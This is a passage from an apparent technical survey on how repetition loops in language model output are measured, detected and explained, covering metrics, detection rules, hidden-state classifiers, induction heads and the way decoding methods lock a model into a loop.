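A repetition score of 0 would be a fault, because an article about monetary policy, for example, has to repeat the four-gram "the Bank of England" many times. Xu and colleagues make the same point about names and set phrases, and conclude that the best model has repetition scores close to those of human text.

Some remedies reduce repetition to well below the level in human text. When Welleck and colleagues combined top-p sampling with unlikelihood training, which teaches a model to avoid repeats, one version had a seq-rep-4 of 0.0003, a twentieth of the human value. This is the lowest score in the paper, and its distance from the human value suggests that the model avoids even useful repetition.

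Testers also have to measure the human value in their own set-up. Welleck and colleagues report 0.006 and Xu and colleagues report 0.011, although both describe the same test articles, lengths and formula. Small differences in preparing the text could explain the difference. It doesn't matter for greedy decoding, but a model that scores 0.010 would be more repetitive than human text by the first baseline and slightly less repetitive by the second.

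### Measurements on current models

Researchers still use seq-rep-4. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) played 40 recorded conversations of up to an hour to five recent models that listen and speak at the same time. They calculated seq-rep-4 in overlapping windows of 32 words and counted a conversation as repetitive if two windows in a row scored at least 0.30. In their examples, a window scores roughly 0.30 when one phrase occurs three times in it. PersonaPlex became repetitive in 36 of the 40 conversations and Moshi in 26.

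These models produce text alongside their speech, and the counts come from that text. When Kim and colleagues transcribed the audio and applied the same rule, both models became repetitive in all 40 conversations. Some repetition that listeners hear is evidently missing from the text. But the transcription software may also add repetition. For a repaired version of Moshi, 2 conversations counted as repetitive with one version of the software and 8 with another.

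*Context Tokens are Anchors* (2026) measures how often words repeat consecutively, which it calls the adjacent repetition rate, in image captions from diffusion models. These models fill in many positions of a text at once. The unmodified model repeated tokens severely when it stored and reused earlier calculations to save time.

Tanaka-Ishii compared 100 long stories from each of four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, with novels of similar length. The older models produced many long, uninformative repeats. These largely disappeared in GPT-5, whose longest repeats are similar to those in novels. But as the passages being compared get longer, the number of different ones grows faster in GPT-5's stories than in novels. Tanaka-Ishii interprets this as weaker reuse of what the story has already established, which a test for excessive repetition alone would miss.

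### Repetition in different words

N-gram measures can miss most of the repetition in a text when a repeated sentence is changed slightly. If "the cat sat on the mat ." appears twice in a row, seq-rep-4 is 0.36 and consecutive sentence repetition is 1. Changing the second sentence to "the cat lay on the mat ." lowers them to 0.09 and 0. If the second sentence is instead "a feline was resting on the rug .", both are 0, although the second sentence adds no new information.

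Comparing sets of words helps detect repetition when the change is small. *RoViST* (2022), a method for evaluating stories written about pictures, uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of different words across both. The sentences with "sat" and "lay" share five of seven words, which gives 0.71. The "feline" sentence shares only "on", "the" and the full stop with the original, which gives 0.27, so this measure still misses a true paraphrase.

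Detecting paraphrases requires a measure of meaning. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a neural network to turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. For a text of $K$ sentences with vectors $u_1, \dots, u_K$, its measure SBERT-Div is:

$$\text{SBERT-Div} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(u_i, u_j)$$

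The cosine is close to 1 for sentences with nearly the same meaning, so a score near 0 indicates a text that keeps repeating the same point. A score near 1 indicates unrelated sentences. A good story should fall in between, so this measure too needs a human baseline.

However, averaging over all pairs makes SBERT-Div insensitive to repeated ideas. If paraphrases have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs 0.3, a text of 20 sentences that states ten ideas twice each, in different words, would score 0.67, while one with 20 different ideas would score 0.70. Averaging each sentence's highest similarity to any earlier sentence separates the two texts much better, giving 0.62 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

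*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* proposes correlation dimension, a measure from fractal geometry. It averaged 6.27 for normal texts and 1.83 for openly repetitive ones. It barely changed when Japanese novels were converted to a different script, so spelling has little effect on it, but detecting an idea that returns in new words is harder.

Testers can check any such measure by adding paraphrases to human texts and seeing whether the score changes. *OpenMEVA* (2021), a benchmark for measures of story quality, built such test cases. It kept only paraphrases that were close to the original in meaning but shared few of its words, so that counting shared words would not be enough to find them.

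## Deciding whether a text is stuck in a loop

A loop rate is the share of generated texts that a yes-or-no rule classifies as looping. Researchers use very different rules, and switching from one to another can more than double the loop rate for the same texts.

### Rules that count copies

Under most rules, a text counts as looping if a span of tokens occurs several times in a row. In the 2019 GPT-2 experiment, Holtzman and colleagues required a phrase of at least two tokens to occur three times at the end of the text. In their 2021 paper on MAUVE, a score that compares generated text with human text, Pillutla and colleagues required only two copies at the end, and the phrase could be any length.

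Chen and Wang look anywhere in the text for a span of at least 4 tokens that occurs at least 5 times in a row, with the copies covering at least 60 tokens in total. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens occurs in it at least 20 times, whether or not the copies are adjacent.

The Gemma experiments in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* used two checks. The first detects a tight loop, in which a span of 5 to 40 tokens occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the text. The second detects a list that has begun to repeat a single answer. It strips list numbers and bullets, ignores capitalisation and extra spaces, and requires four identical lines in a row.

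To check whether a text ends in a repeating sequence of $L$ tokens, software can work backwards from the last token, comparing each token with the one $L$ places before it until two differ. If $m$ tokens match, the text ends with $m/L + 1$ copies of the sequence. For three copies of a 7-token sentence, 14 tokens match, and 14/7 + 1 = 3. The software repeats this for every plausible value of $L$. The method still works if the length limit cuts off the last copy.

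Suppose a text consists only of copies of one word, one 7-token sentence or one 100-token paragraph. The rules need these numbers of copies before they class it as a loop:

| Rule | One-token word | 7-token sentence | 100-token paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillutla and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Holtzman and colleagues | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Tight-loop check for Gemma | 15 | 3 | never |
| Chen and Wang | 60 | 9 | 5 |
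| Pipis and colleagues | 49 | 24 | 20 |

For the 7-token sentence, Chen and Wang's rule requires nine copies because eight cover only 56 tokens. Under the 30-token rule, matching runs start 7 tokens apart and may overlap. The twentieth run starts after 133 tokens and ends at token 163, in the 24th copy.

Which rule is stricter can depend on the loop. Chen and Wang's rule requires more copies of a single word than the 30-token rule does, but only a quarter as many copies of the paragraph. Loop rates from different rules are therefore not comparable. For example, Pipis and colleagues found loops in 30% of the greedy responses of OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Comparing this figure with the 73.66% for GPT-2 would not show which model loops more, even if the tasks had been the same.

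### The same texts under different rules

Chen and Wang applied five versions of their rule to the same 1,780 texts and to another 1,780 generated with DRY. DRY, the remedy from *Don't Repeat Yourself*, penalises tokens that would extend a verbatim copy of earlier text.

| Minimum copies in a row and total length | Loops, default settings | Loops with DRY | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, 30 tokens | 309 | 129 | 58% |
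| 4 copies, 40 tokens | 262 | 116 | 56% |
| 5 copies, 60 tokens | 233 | 109 | 53% |
| 8 copies, 100 tokens | 184 | 99 | 46% |
| 10 copies, 150 tokens | 169 | 90 | 47% |

The loop rate under default settings falls from 17.4% to 9.5% as the rule gets stricter. DRY roughly halves the number of loops under every version of the rule, so the choice of rule affects the loop rate much more than it affects the conclusion about DRY.

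The Gemma researchers compared their own checks with an independently designed detector from Antidoom, a training method for preventing loops from the company Liquid AI. They ran both on Qwen3.5-4B's responses to 400 prompts. Antidoom's detector flagged 181 responses, and the researchers' checks flagged 74. After the researchers edited some of the model's parameters, the counts fell to 104 and 42, a reduction of about 43% under both.

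Such agreement is not guaranteed, so it is worth testing a few cutoffs. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) did this for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, using a rule based on repeated five-token runs and the length ratio. The researchers chose their cutoffs before the main test, after inspecting 100 transcripts to see how much repetition normal ones contained, and then tried a looser and a stricter setting. The smallest Whisper model looped more after compression under all three settings. Results for individual accents were less stable. Only three of the five West African accents the paper highlights showed a statistically significant increase under every setting.

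For every text, a tester can also save the length of the repeated span, the number of copies and their position. Anyone who prefers another rule can then recalculate the loop rate without generating the texts again.

### Compression ratio

Compression programs such as gzip shrink a text partly by replacing repeated passages with short references to an earlier copy. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so text stuck in a loop has a high ratio.

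A simplified compressor stores new text unchanged and replaces each repeated passage with a 3-byte instruction to copy earlier text. The sentence "the cat sat on the mat." takes 24 bytes, including the space after it. Ten copies take 240 bytes and compress to 24 + 3 = 27, since one instruction covers all nine repeats, giving a compression ratio of 8.9. Two copies have a ratio of 1.8 and three have 2.7. Real gzip also gives common characters shorter codes and adds fixed overhead, so its figures differ.

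Whisper uses this ratio to decide when to redo a transcription. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, describes the procedure. Whisper first transcribes each 30-second window at temperature 0. If the gzip ratio is above 2.4, or the average log-probability per token is below −1, it tries again with the temperature raised by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1.0. The probability check alone would miss most loops, because an average of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%, while the tokens in a loop often have probabilities near 100%.

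Adding this fallback did not change Whisper's word error rate on any of the seven test sets, perhaps because loops were rare in them. The fallback may also be missing in practice, since *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, has no setting for the compression threshold.

The ratio should be computed over a short window, because text without repetition before the loop lowers it. With 2,000 bytes of such text before the loop, it takes 120 copies of the cat sentence to reach a ratio of 2.4 with the simplified compressor, compared with three when the loop stands alone.

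A threshold that suits speech can also fail on structured output. Suppose a model correctly writes ten JSON records of the form {"name": "Ana", "paid": false}, each with a different three-letter name. The simplified compressor gives them a ratio of about 3.5, because everything except the names repeats.

### False alarms

Chen and Wang gave two models 12 tasks that asked for repetition, such as copying a sentence five or eight times. With default settings, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 95% of attempts and Qwen3-4B in 91%. Five correct copies of a 12-token sentence cover 60 tokens, so they would count as a failure under Chen and Wang's loop rule.

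A correct answer to an arithmetic problem can also look like a loop. For example, 1/7 written to a hundred decimal places repeats the digits 142857 over and over. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to make models loop. None of the problems requires more than 500 digits, so the paper counts repeated digits as a loop only if the repetition is longer than 500 tokens.

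Other rules can wrongly flag code and logs as loops. A program that ends with four closing braces on separate lines meets the list-collapse condition, because the check ignores indentation and the lines are otherwise identical. If every entry in a server log shares the same 30 tokens of fixed text, twenty correct entries count as a loop under the rule of Pipis and colleagues, even though no two entries are the same. A rule that requires adjacent copies would not flag this log, because the timestamps and other details differ.

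If the true number of repetitions is known, the tester can compare the output with it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* used 1,440 audio clips in which a known unit repeats a known number of times, and divided the number of repeats in each transcript by the true number. A ratio of 1 means the transcript has the right number of repeats, even if the clip is very repetitive. The 95th percentile was 1.00 for Whisper's large-v3 model and 18.3 for its faster turbo model, so in the worst 5% of clips turbo wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the clip contained.

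### Misses

When Gemma 4's E2B model listed the 88 constellations, one answer was mostly correct up to number 47 and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41 entries. The entry numbers kept changing, so no exact copies followed one another, and none of the rules in the first table would detect the failure. The list-collapse check detects it because it removes the numbers first. A compression-ratio threshold low enough to flag those 41 lines would also flag the correct JSON records, because the simplified compressor gives the lines a ratio of about 2.6, which is lower than the ratio for the records.

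Rules that check only the end of a text miss loops that stop before the text ends. Chen and Wang tested a stronger version of DRY on 360 structured texts from each of two models. Loops still appeared in 8 texts from one model, ending after a median of 6 repetitions, and in 6 texts from the other, ending after a median of 5. None ran to the length limit. Under Holtzman and colleagues' rule, a text with such a loop counts as free of loops if it finishes normally.

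These rules also miss repetition in different words. With a longer length limit, Gemma 4's 31B model sometimes generated thousands of tokens about the title of a single television episode, repeatedly doubting its answer and starting over. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* calls this doom looping. Some of these texts eventually became exact loops, but others kept rephrasing the same doubts until they reached the limit, and the detector did not flag those. The similarity measures from the previous section suit such cases better, but they also need a cutoff.

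### Checking a rule against human judgement

The most direct way to measure how often a rule is wrong is to have people label a sample of texts without seeing the rule's results. The Gemma researchers did this for 81 outputs. The first two judgements agreed on 69 texts and a third decided the other 12, so a loop is not always obvious even to a human reader. In the end, 44 texts were labelled repetitive and 37 were not.

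| Detector | Loops found | Loops missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma researchers' checks | 36 | 8 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Antidoom's detector | 26 | 18 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are repetitive, and recall is the share of repetitive texts that the detector flags. Four of the five false alarms came from lines that were empty after the list check stripped them, which is easy to fix. The eight misses contained repeated blocks that were longer than 40 tokens or varied between copies.

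In this sample, Antidoom's detector flagged fewer texts overall than the researchers' checks did (27 against 41), but it flagged more than twice as many of the Qwen responses. A detector that flags relatively few texts from one model may flag relatively many from another, so the audit has to use texts from the model under test.

The sample must also include texts that the rule did not flag, or it cannot reveal any loops the rule missed. The researchers deliberately included many flagged texts, so the precision in the table is a poor guide to ordinary use. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts loop, and a rule detects 8 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises about 10 false alarms, so more than half of the flagged texts are fine. When loops are rare, it is often practical to read every flagged text and discard the false alarms.

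### Reporting loops separately from quality

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested models that read text from scanned pages and reported a degeneration rate alongside the quality score. They flagged an output only if it reached the length limit and contained repeated n-grams. This rule avoids flagging long pages and repetitive tables that end normally, but it misses loops in outputs that stop before the limit.

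The separate degeneration rate showed differences that the quality score did not. Qwen3-VL-8B and olmOCR-2-7B had quality scores of 0.829 and 0.823, but Qwen3-VL-8B degenerated on 28 of the 496 pages (5.65%) and olmOCR-2-7B on 7 (1.41%). Further training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's quality score from 0.549 to 0.819, but its degeneration rate also rose, from 0.60% to 3.23%.

### Detecting loops during generation

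A rule that counts copies can also run while the model is writing, but it can detect a loop only after the copies have appeared. Some researchers instead look for loops in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token before making its prediction. This requires access to the model's internals, so it does not work for models available only through a company's online service.

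Duan and colleagues used hidden states to predict loops of repeated sentences in reasoning models. They trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give sentence $i$ a score $x_i$. The score is positive if the sentence resembles text inside a loop. The classifier distinguished looping text from normal text with an accuracy above 99% for both models they examined. Predicting a loop before it starts is harder, because individual sentences in normal reasoning can also have high scores.

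They therefore accumulated the evidence with a cumulative-sum test:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in texts without loops, so $S_i$ grows only when a sentence scores above that average. The alarm goes off when $S_i$ exceeds a threshold for several sentences in a row. Suppose $r$ is 0.2, the threshold is 1, and the alarm requires two sentences. Scores of 0.1, 0.9, −0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give sums of 0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.3. The single high score at the second sentence doesn't trigger the alarm, but the run of high scores starting at the fourth triggers it at the sixth.

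Across eight models, the test predicted 64% to 76% of loops before the repetition began. Its correct warnings came an average of 37 to 51 sentences ahead, depending on the model. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of texts without loops. Triggering the alarm after a single sentence above the threshold raised detection to 72% to 86%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 40% to 62%.

Those false-alarm rates are too high for automatically stopping a model that rarely loops. The lowest was 24%, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the test caught 74% of loops. If 50 of 1,000 responses were going to loop, the test would stop about 37 of them, along with 228 normal ones.

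In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) took on the easier task of recognising repetition once it has begun. They split 1,000 reasoning texts per model into paragraphs and used a separate neural network to compare each paragraph with earlier ones. They counted a paragraph as a repeat if its similarity to an earlier one was at least 0.99, which allows slight changes but not real paraphrases. After a run of repeats, they labelled everything that followed as part of the loop. They trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from the hidden state at each paragraph break.

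The classifier takes little compute because it examines only one token per paragraph. The text is cut once the classifier flags two paragraphs in a row. Xie and colleagues tested it on the same DeepSeek model with four sets of questions, using both greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 0.6. A standard measure of such a classifier is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen looping paragraph above a randomly chosen normal one. This was at least 95% in seven of the eight tests and 80% in the eighth, which used sampling on problems from a mathematics contest.

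Sampling also makes it less clear that cutting is right. On the contest problems, near-copies made up 82% of the paragraphs after the cutting point with greedy decoding but only 14% with sampling, so cutting the sampled texts there would mostly discard paragraphs that were not near-copies.

Hidden states may not reveal whether repetition is harmful. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team decomposed hidden states into features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable property of the text. They looked for features that became more active between the first and last occurrence of the same token in an endless loop. In Qwen3-8B, some of these features rose sharply when a loop began and stayed high, but remained near zero in text without repetition. Strengthening them made the model repeat itself and suppressing them reduced repetition, so these features help cause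 repetition.

The same features were also highly active when the model repeated a user's instruction on request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. The team had expected such harmless repetition to involve different features. An alarm based on these features would therefore go off for some correct answers, as would a rule that counts copies. Telling harmless repetition from a loop requires information about what the user asked for.

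## Why loops start and why they continue

People sometimes repeat a phrase and then move on, but a looping model keeps repeating it. A full explanation has to cover both the first repetition (onset) and the failure to stop (persistence). Researchers still disagree about what causes onset, but persistence is better understood, partly because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can measure it directly.

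### The training objective

Welleck and colleagues attribute repetition to two flaws in maximum-likelihood training. First, the loss depends on the probability of the human-written token but not on its rank. If the model gives the human-written token "sat" a probability of 0.30, the loss is 1.2 whether the strongest rival has 0.29 or 0.35, but greedy decoding picks "sat" only in the first case. Second, the model is trained to predict one token at a time, always from human text. During generation, a poor choice becomes part of the context for every later token, and the model was not trained to recover from it.

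Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a term to the loss for every token $c$ that has already occurred in the text and is not the correct next token:

$$-\log(1 - p(c \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}))$$

This term grows as the model gives such a token more probability. Repetition fell when they used the term, and they conclude that the likelihood objective is a primary cause of repetition. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a loss that directly penalises repeated tokens should reduce repetition whatever its cause.

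### Repetition in the training data

Li and colleagues argue that models learn to repeat from repetitive training text. They used five datasets, including Wikipedia articles, web pages and legal texts. They sorted each dataset by seq-rep-2, split it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. In every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive greedy output, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

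Repetitive texts may also differ in other ways, such as containing more lists, so Li and colleagues ran an experiment on complete datasets. During training, they hid a random 60% of the repeated phrases from the model's attention mechanism, which draws information from earlier tokens. They called this repetition dropout. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

| seq-rep-2 of greedy output | Wikipedia | Legal texts | Web pages |
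|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Human text | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Hiding repeated phrases during training (repetition dropout) reduced repetition in the output far more than hiding random tokens did, so learning from repetition contributes to the problem. But learning from repetition also helps the model predict human text. Repetition dropout raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 22.0 to 28.3, while hiding random tokens raised it only to 23.5.

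The benefit comes mainly from words related to the topic. An article that mentions "brigadier generals" once is likely to mention them again. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier occurrence of such a word from a normally trained model, the model gave the later one a noticeably lower probability. Hiding earlier occurrences of grammatical words such as "the" made little difference.

The training data also affects repetition when developers adapt a model to follow instructions. Llama 2 7B had a seq-rep-2 of 47.8% before this training and 15.1% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with little repetition. It was 54.1% after training on more repetitive instructions made from Wikipedia. This may help explain why chat models loop less than the models they come from, although the two sets also differ in content.

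### Words that lead back to themselves

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) traces repetition to a property of language itself. The paper simplifies the language model to a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the current one. A table called the transition matrix gives, for each pair of words, the probability that the second follows the first.

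With greedy decoding, every word in a Markov model has exactly one successor, so the text starts to loop as soon as any word occurs twice. If "the" leads to "end", "end" to "of", and "of" back to "the", the text repeats "the end of" forever.

For decoding methods that allow several successors, Fu and colleagues define a score called the average repetition probability:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

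Here $B$ is the transition matrix without the end token, $n$ is the vocabulary size, and $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(B^{2k})$ is the sum of each word's probability of returning to itself after $2k$ steps, the length of two rounds of a $k$-word loop.

Suppose a language has only two words, and the text has a 10% chance of ending after each word. If each word can be followed only by the other, $R$ is 8.5. If each can be followed by either word with equal probability, $R$ is 0.68. The score is useful for comparison, but despite its name it is not a probability, since it can exceed 1.

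In the theory, a word's inflow is the sum of the probabilities of reaching it from every other word. If "of", "in" and "to" lead to "the" with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, they add 0.75 to its inflow. High inflow makes a loop easier to enter because many paths lead back to the word.

To test this, Fu and colleagues merged common pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, which removes the step between the two words. Their n-gram repetition score fell from 0.215 with ordinary temperature sampling to 0.156 with merged pairs, at similar perplexity relative to human text. Merging can also change which n-grams a score counts, so some of the reduction may come from the change in counting.

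Later tests suggest that inflow matters less than whether a pair repeats within a text. Li and colleagues merged only the high-inflow pairs that also repeated within a text. This reduced seq-rep-2 from 47.1% to 43.6%, nearly as far as merging all high-inflow pairs (41.9%). Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs instead raised it to 52.4%.

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tested the theory on existing models. Starting from 96 random pairs of tokens, the test repeatedly added each model's most probable next token, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. In 12 of the 13 models that could be compared, the token where sequences most often ended up was among the top 10% of tokens by inflow. But frequent tokens tend to have high inflow, and among the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the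 end point's inflow typically ranked only at the 32nd percentile.

### Human writers avoid the obvious

Human text has a much lower probability per token than beam search output, so a more thorough search would move further from human writing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore rejected the explanation that beam search had missed better texts with higher probabilities.

Their own explanation, mentioned earlier, draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation. They conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious. This explains dullness better than loops, since a model could be dull without repeating itself, by writing one new platitude after another.

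Li and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, and their results partly support this. Among the OPT models, released in 2022, repetition dropped sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters but little after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

All four explanations attribute the problem to the model's probabilities, so a better search for the most probable text should not help. They differ on whether those probabilities are wrong. Welleck and colleagues think they are, and expect a better training objective to fix them. If Fu and colleagues or Holtzman and colleagues are right, a model could describe human language accurately and still produce repetitive text under greedy decoding.

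The evidence for the training objective as a cause is easier to reconcile with the evidence for the data. Welleck and colleagues reduced repetition by changing the objective while keeping the same data. Li and colleagues also reduced it, using the standard objective but changing how much repetition the model could learn from. Likelihood training on text with useful repetition rewards copying, so changing either the objective or the data can reduce the model's tendency to copy.

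Li and colleagues go further and argue that other remedies work mainly because they penalise repetition in the training data. They tested this with ScaleGrad, a method that shifts training towards words that are new to the text. Applying it to all earlier words reduced seq-rep-2 from 47.1% to 12.5%. Applying it only to repeated words gave 17.5%, and an equally large random set of earlier words gave 23.0%. Repeated words were the better target, but the random set still achieved about 70% of the reduction from using all earlier words, so repetition in the data is probably not the whole explanation.

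Vera Zúñiga also found differences between models that their training data cannot explain. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are similar in size and were both trained on the Pile, yet Pythia ended up repeating one token forever from 43% of the starting token pairs, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo. Other sizes in each family showed the same contrast. The cause could be the tokeniser, the training schedule or another design choice. However, this behaviour disappeared in four of six models when they had 16 tokens of context instead of two, so the contrast may not apply to normal text.

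Reasoning models may have an additional cause, learning errors, which the next section covers.

### Each copy makes the next more probable

Once a phrase has occurred, it becomes more likely to occur again. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random strings of tokens. Xu and colleagues measured this in detail and called it the self-reinforcement effect.

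They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and repeated each one 100 times. Then they fed these texts to a 16-layer model and recorded the probability it gave each token. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability and the share of tokens that were now the model's top prediction both rose with the number of copies, then levelled off. When every token in a sentence is the top prediction, greedy decoding copies the sentence exactly.

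Sentences that were initially more probable reinforced themselves more strongly. Greedy decoding tends to write such sentences, which makes it especially prone to loops. According to Xu and colleagues, sampling helps because it writes less probable sentences and can pick a different token even when the top prediction would continue the repetition.

A Markov model in which the next word depends only on the current one can't explain this effect, because it would make the tenth copy of a sentence no more probable than the second.

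Models are unlikely to have learned this behaviour from sentences repeated back to back, which make up only about 0.02% of sentences in Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues see it as a by-product of learning useful repetition. They found that topic words in human text are also generally more probable the second time they appear. In their examples, a model trained with repetition dropout still repeated some phrases but did not get stuck in endless loops.

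### Induction heads

Nearly all current language models contain attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to the current position. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of the sequence A B C A B, which an induction head would continue with C.

The mechanism takes two steps. First, a head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C carries the information that B came before it. Then, at the second B, the induction head attends to that position and raises the probability of C.

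This works for any tokens, even random ones, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. That would explain why repetition also reinforced itself in Xu and colleagues' random strings. Each new copy adds another place where C follows B, which may be why the probability keeps rising.

The evidence is clearest in small models, which become worse at continuing patterns when induction heads are removed. The mechanism is more complex in larger models. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers removed attention heads one by one, starting with those that contributed least to copying. The model's ability to copy declined almost steadily from the first removal, so nearly all heads seem to contribute.

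### Inside looping models

If induction heads need an earlier copy to copy from, they explain why loops continue better than why they start. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found evidence for this distinction in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. They prompted it with the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences, and greedy decoding produced repetition in 82% of cases. For each of these loops, they made a second prompt containing only the repeated phrase, written twice.

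Both prompts led to the same output. After the human sentence, the model's confidence was high from the first repetition, but after the artificial prompt it started low and rose sharply around the second.

Two attention heads helped continue the loop after both kinds of prompt, while other heads were important after only one kind. After the human sentences, the contribution of the first two heads jumped only at the second repetition, when the text contained two copies. A loop may therefore begin in some other way, with copying heads contributing once there is something to copy.

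The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar division between copying, which develops relatively late in training, and a simpler kind of repetition that appears very early. In the simpler kind, attention concentrates on uninformative tokens such as line breaks, and the model can loop even when the prompt contains no repetition.

Individual neurons also contribute to repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models and treated the second occurrence of the repeated sequence as the onset. According to Mahaut and Franzon, the neurons it identified become more active with each repetition. According to the survey, such neurons often amplify the signal from induction heads. The Qwen3-8B features described in the previous section are consistent with these findings, and Chen and Wang cite work by Yao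 and colleagues (2025) that also traces repetition to internal features.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* edited such components permanently. The edits changed two neurons in Gemma 4's E2B model, three of 430,080 in E4B and 1,062 in the 31B model. In the 26B model, they switched off three of 3,840 experts, parts of the network that the model uses selectively. On new prompts and random seeds, the number of texts with loops fell from 46 to 12 out of 384.

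These edits did not reveal a single mechanism behind all loops. When the researchers ranked neurons by their influence on different loops from the same prompt, only about 10% of the top 100 neurons were the same in E4B and 20% in the 31B model. In the 26B model, the chosen edit was not clearly better than random edits of the same size.

In E2B, layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect on the next token of an existing loop, but the most effective edit to a single neuron was in layer 10. The researchers suggest that the later layers commit the model to the next loop token, while the layer 10 edit affects whether the text enters a loop. Starting a loop and continuing it may therefore depend on different parts of the model.

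*LoopGuard* reports that during long loops, some attention heads concentrate on the repeated text at the end. In the models it analyses, attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, so when the text repeats every 20 tokens, the attention pattern does too. Smaller models entered this state earlier and more often.

The paper also cites the key-value cache, which stores earlier calculations for reuse, as a cause of looping. A complete cache only saves time, since recalculating would give essentially the same result. But when memory runs short, many programs keep the tokens that have received the most attention and discard the rest. In a loop, those are the repeated tokens, so the programs may delete the varied text that could have helped the model escape.

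### When decoding removes every exit

Chen and Wang study whether a model that is already looping can escape, rather than how loops start. Each next token is known in advance as long as the loop continues, so they can give the model a text with many copies of a phrase and measure the probability of continuing at each step, without waiting for a loop to occur.

Suppose the repeated phrase has $L$ tokens and the text already contains $k$ copies. Write $q_{j,l}$ for the probability of choosing token $l$ of the next copy when there are $j$ copies so far, after the decoding method has discarded and rescaled tokens. The probability of at least $m$ more copies is:

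$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = \prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} \; \prod_{l=1}^{L} q_{j,l}$$

If a model is repeating a seven-token phrase and gives each token in it a probability of 0.92, pure sampling produces one more copy with probability 0.92^7, or about 0.56, and ten more with probability 0.92^70, or about 0.003. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, the next token of the phrase reaches the threshold by itself at every step, so the software discards every alternative. The probability of ten more copies is then 1, and the loop continues for as long as the model's probabilities stay at this level.

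Chen and Wang say that a position is locked when the loop token is the only one left to choose. They derived the exact condition for each decoding method and measured how often a whole phrase locks:

| Decoding method | A position locks when the loop token | Phrases locked, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | never | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | has a probability of at least 0.9 | 71% to 100% |
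| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | is more than 10 times as probable as any rival | 85% to 100% |
| Greedy decoding | is the most probable token | not measured |

The condition for top-p holds for any p above 0.5. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would also lock the example, since no other token can have a probability above 0.08. Greedy decoding locks most easily, because a probability of 0.40 is enough if the next most likely token has 0.39.

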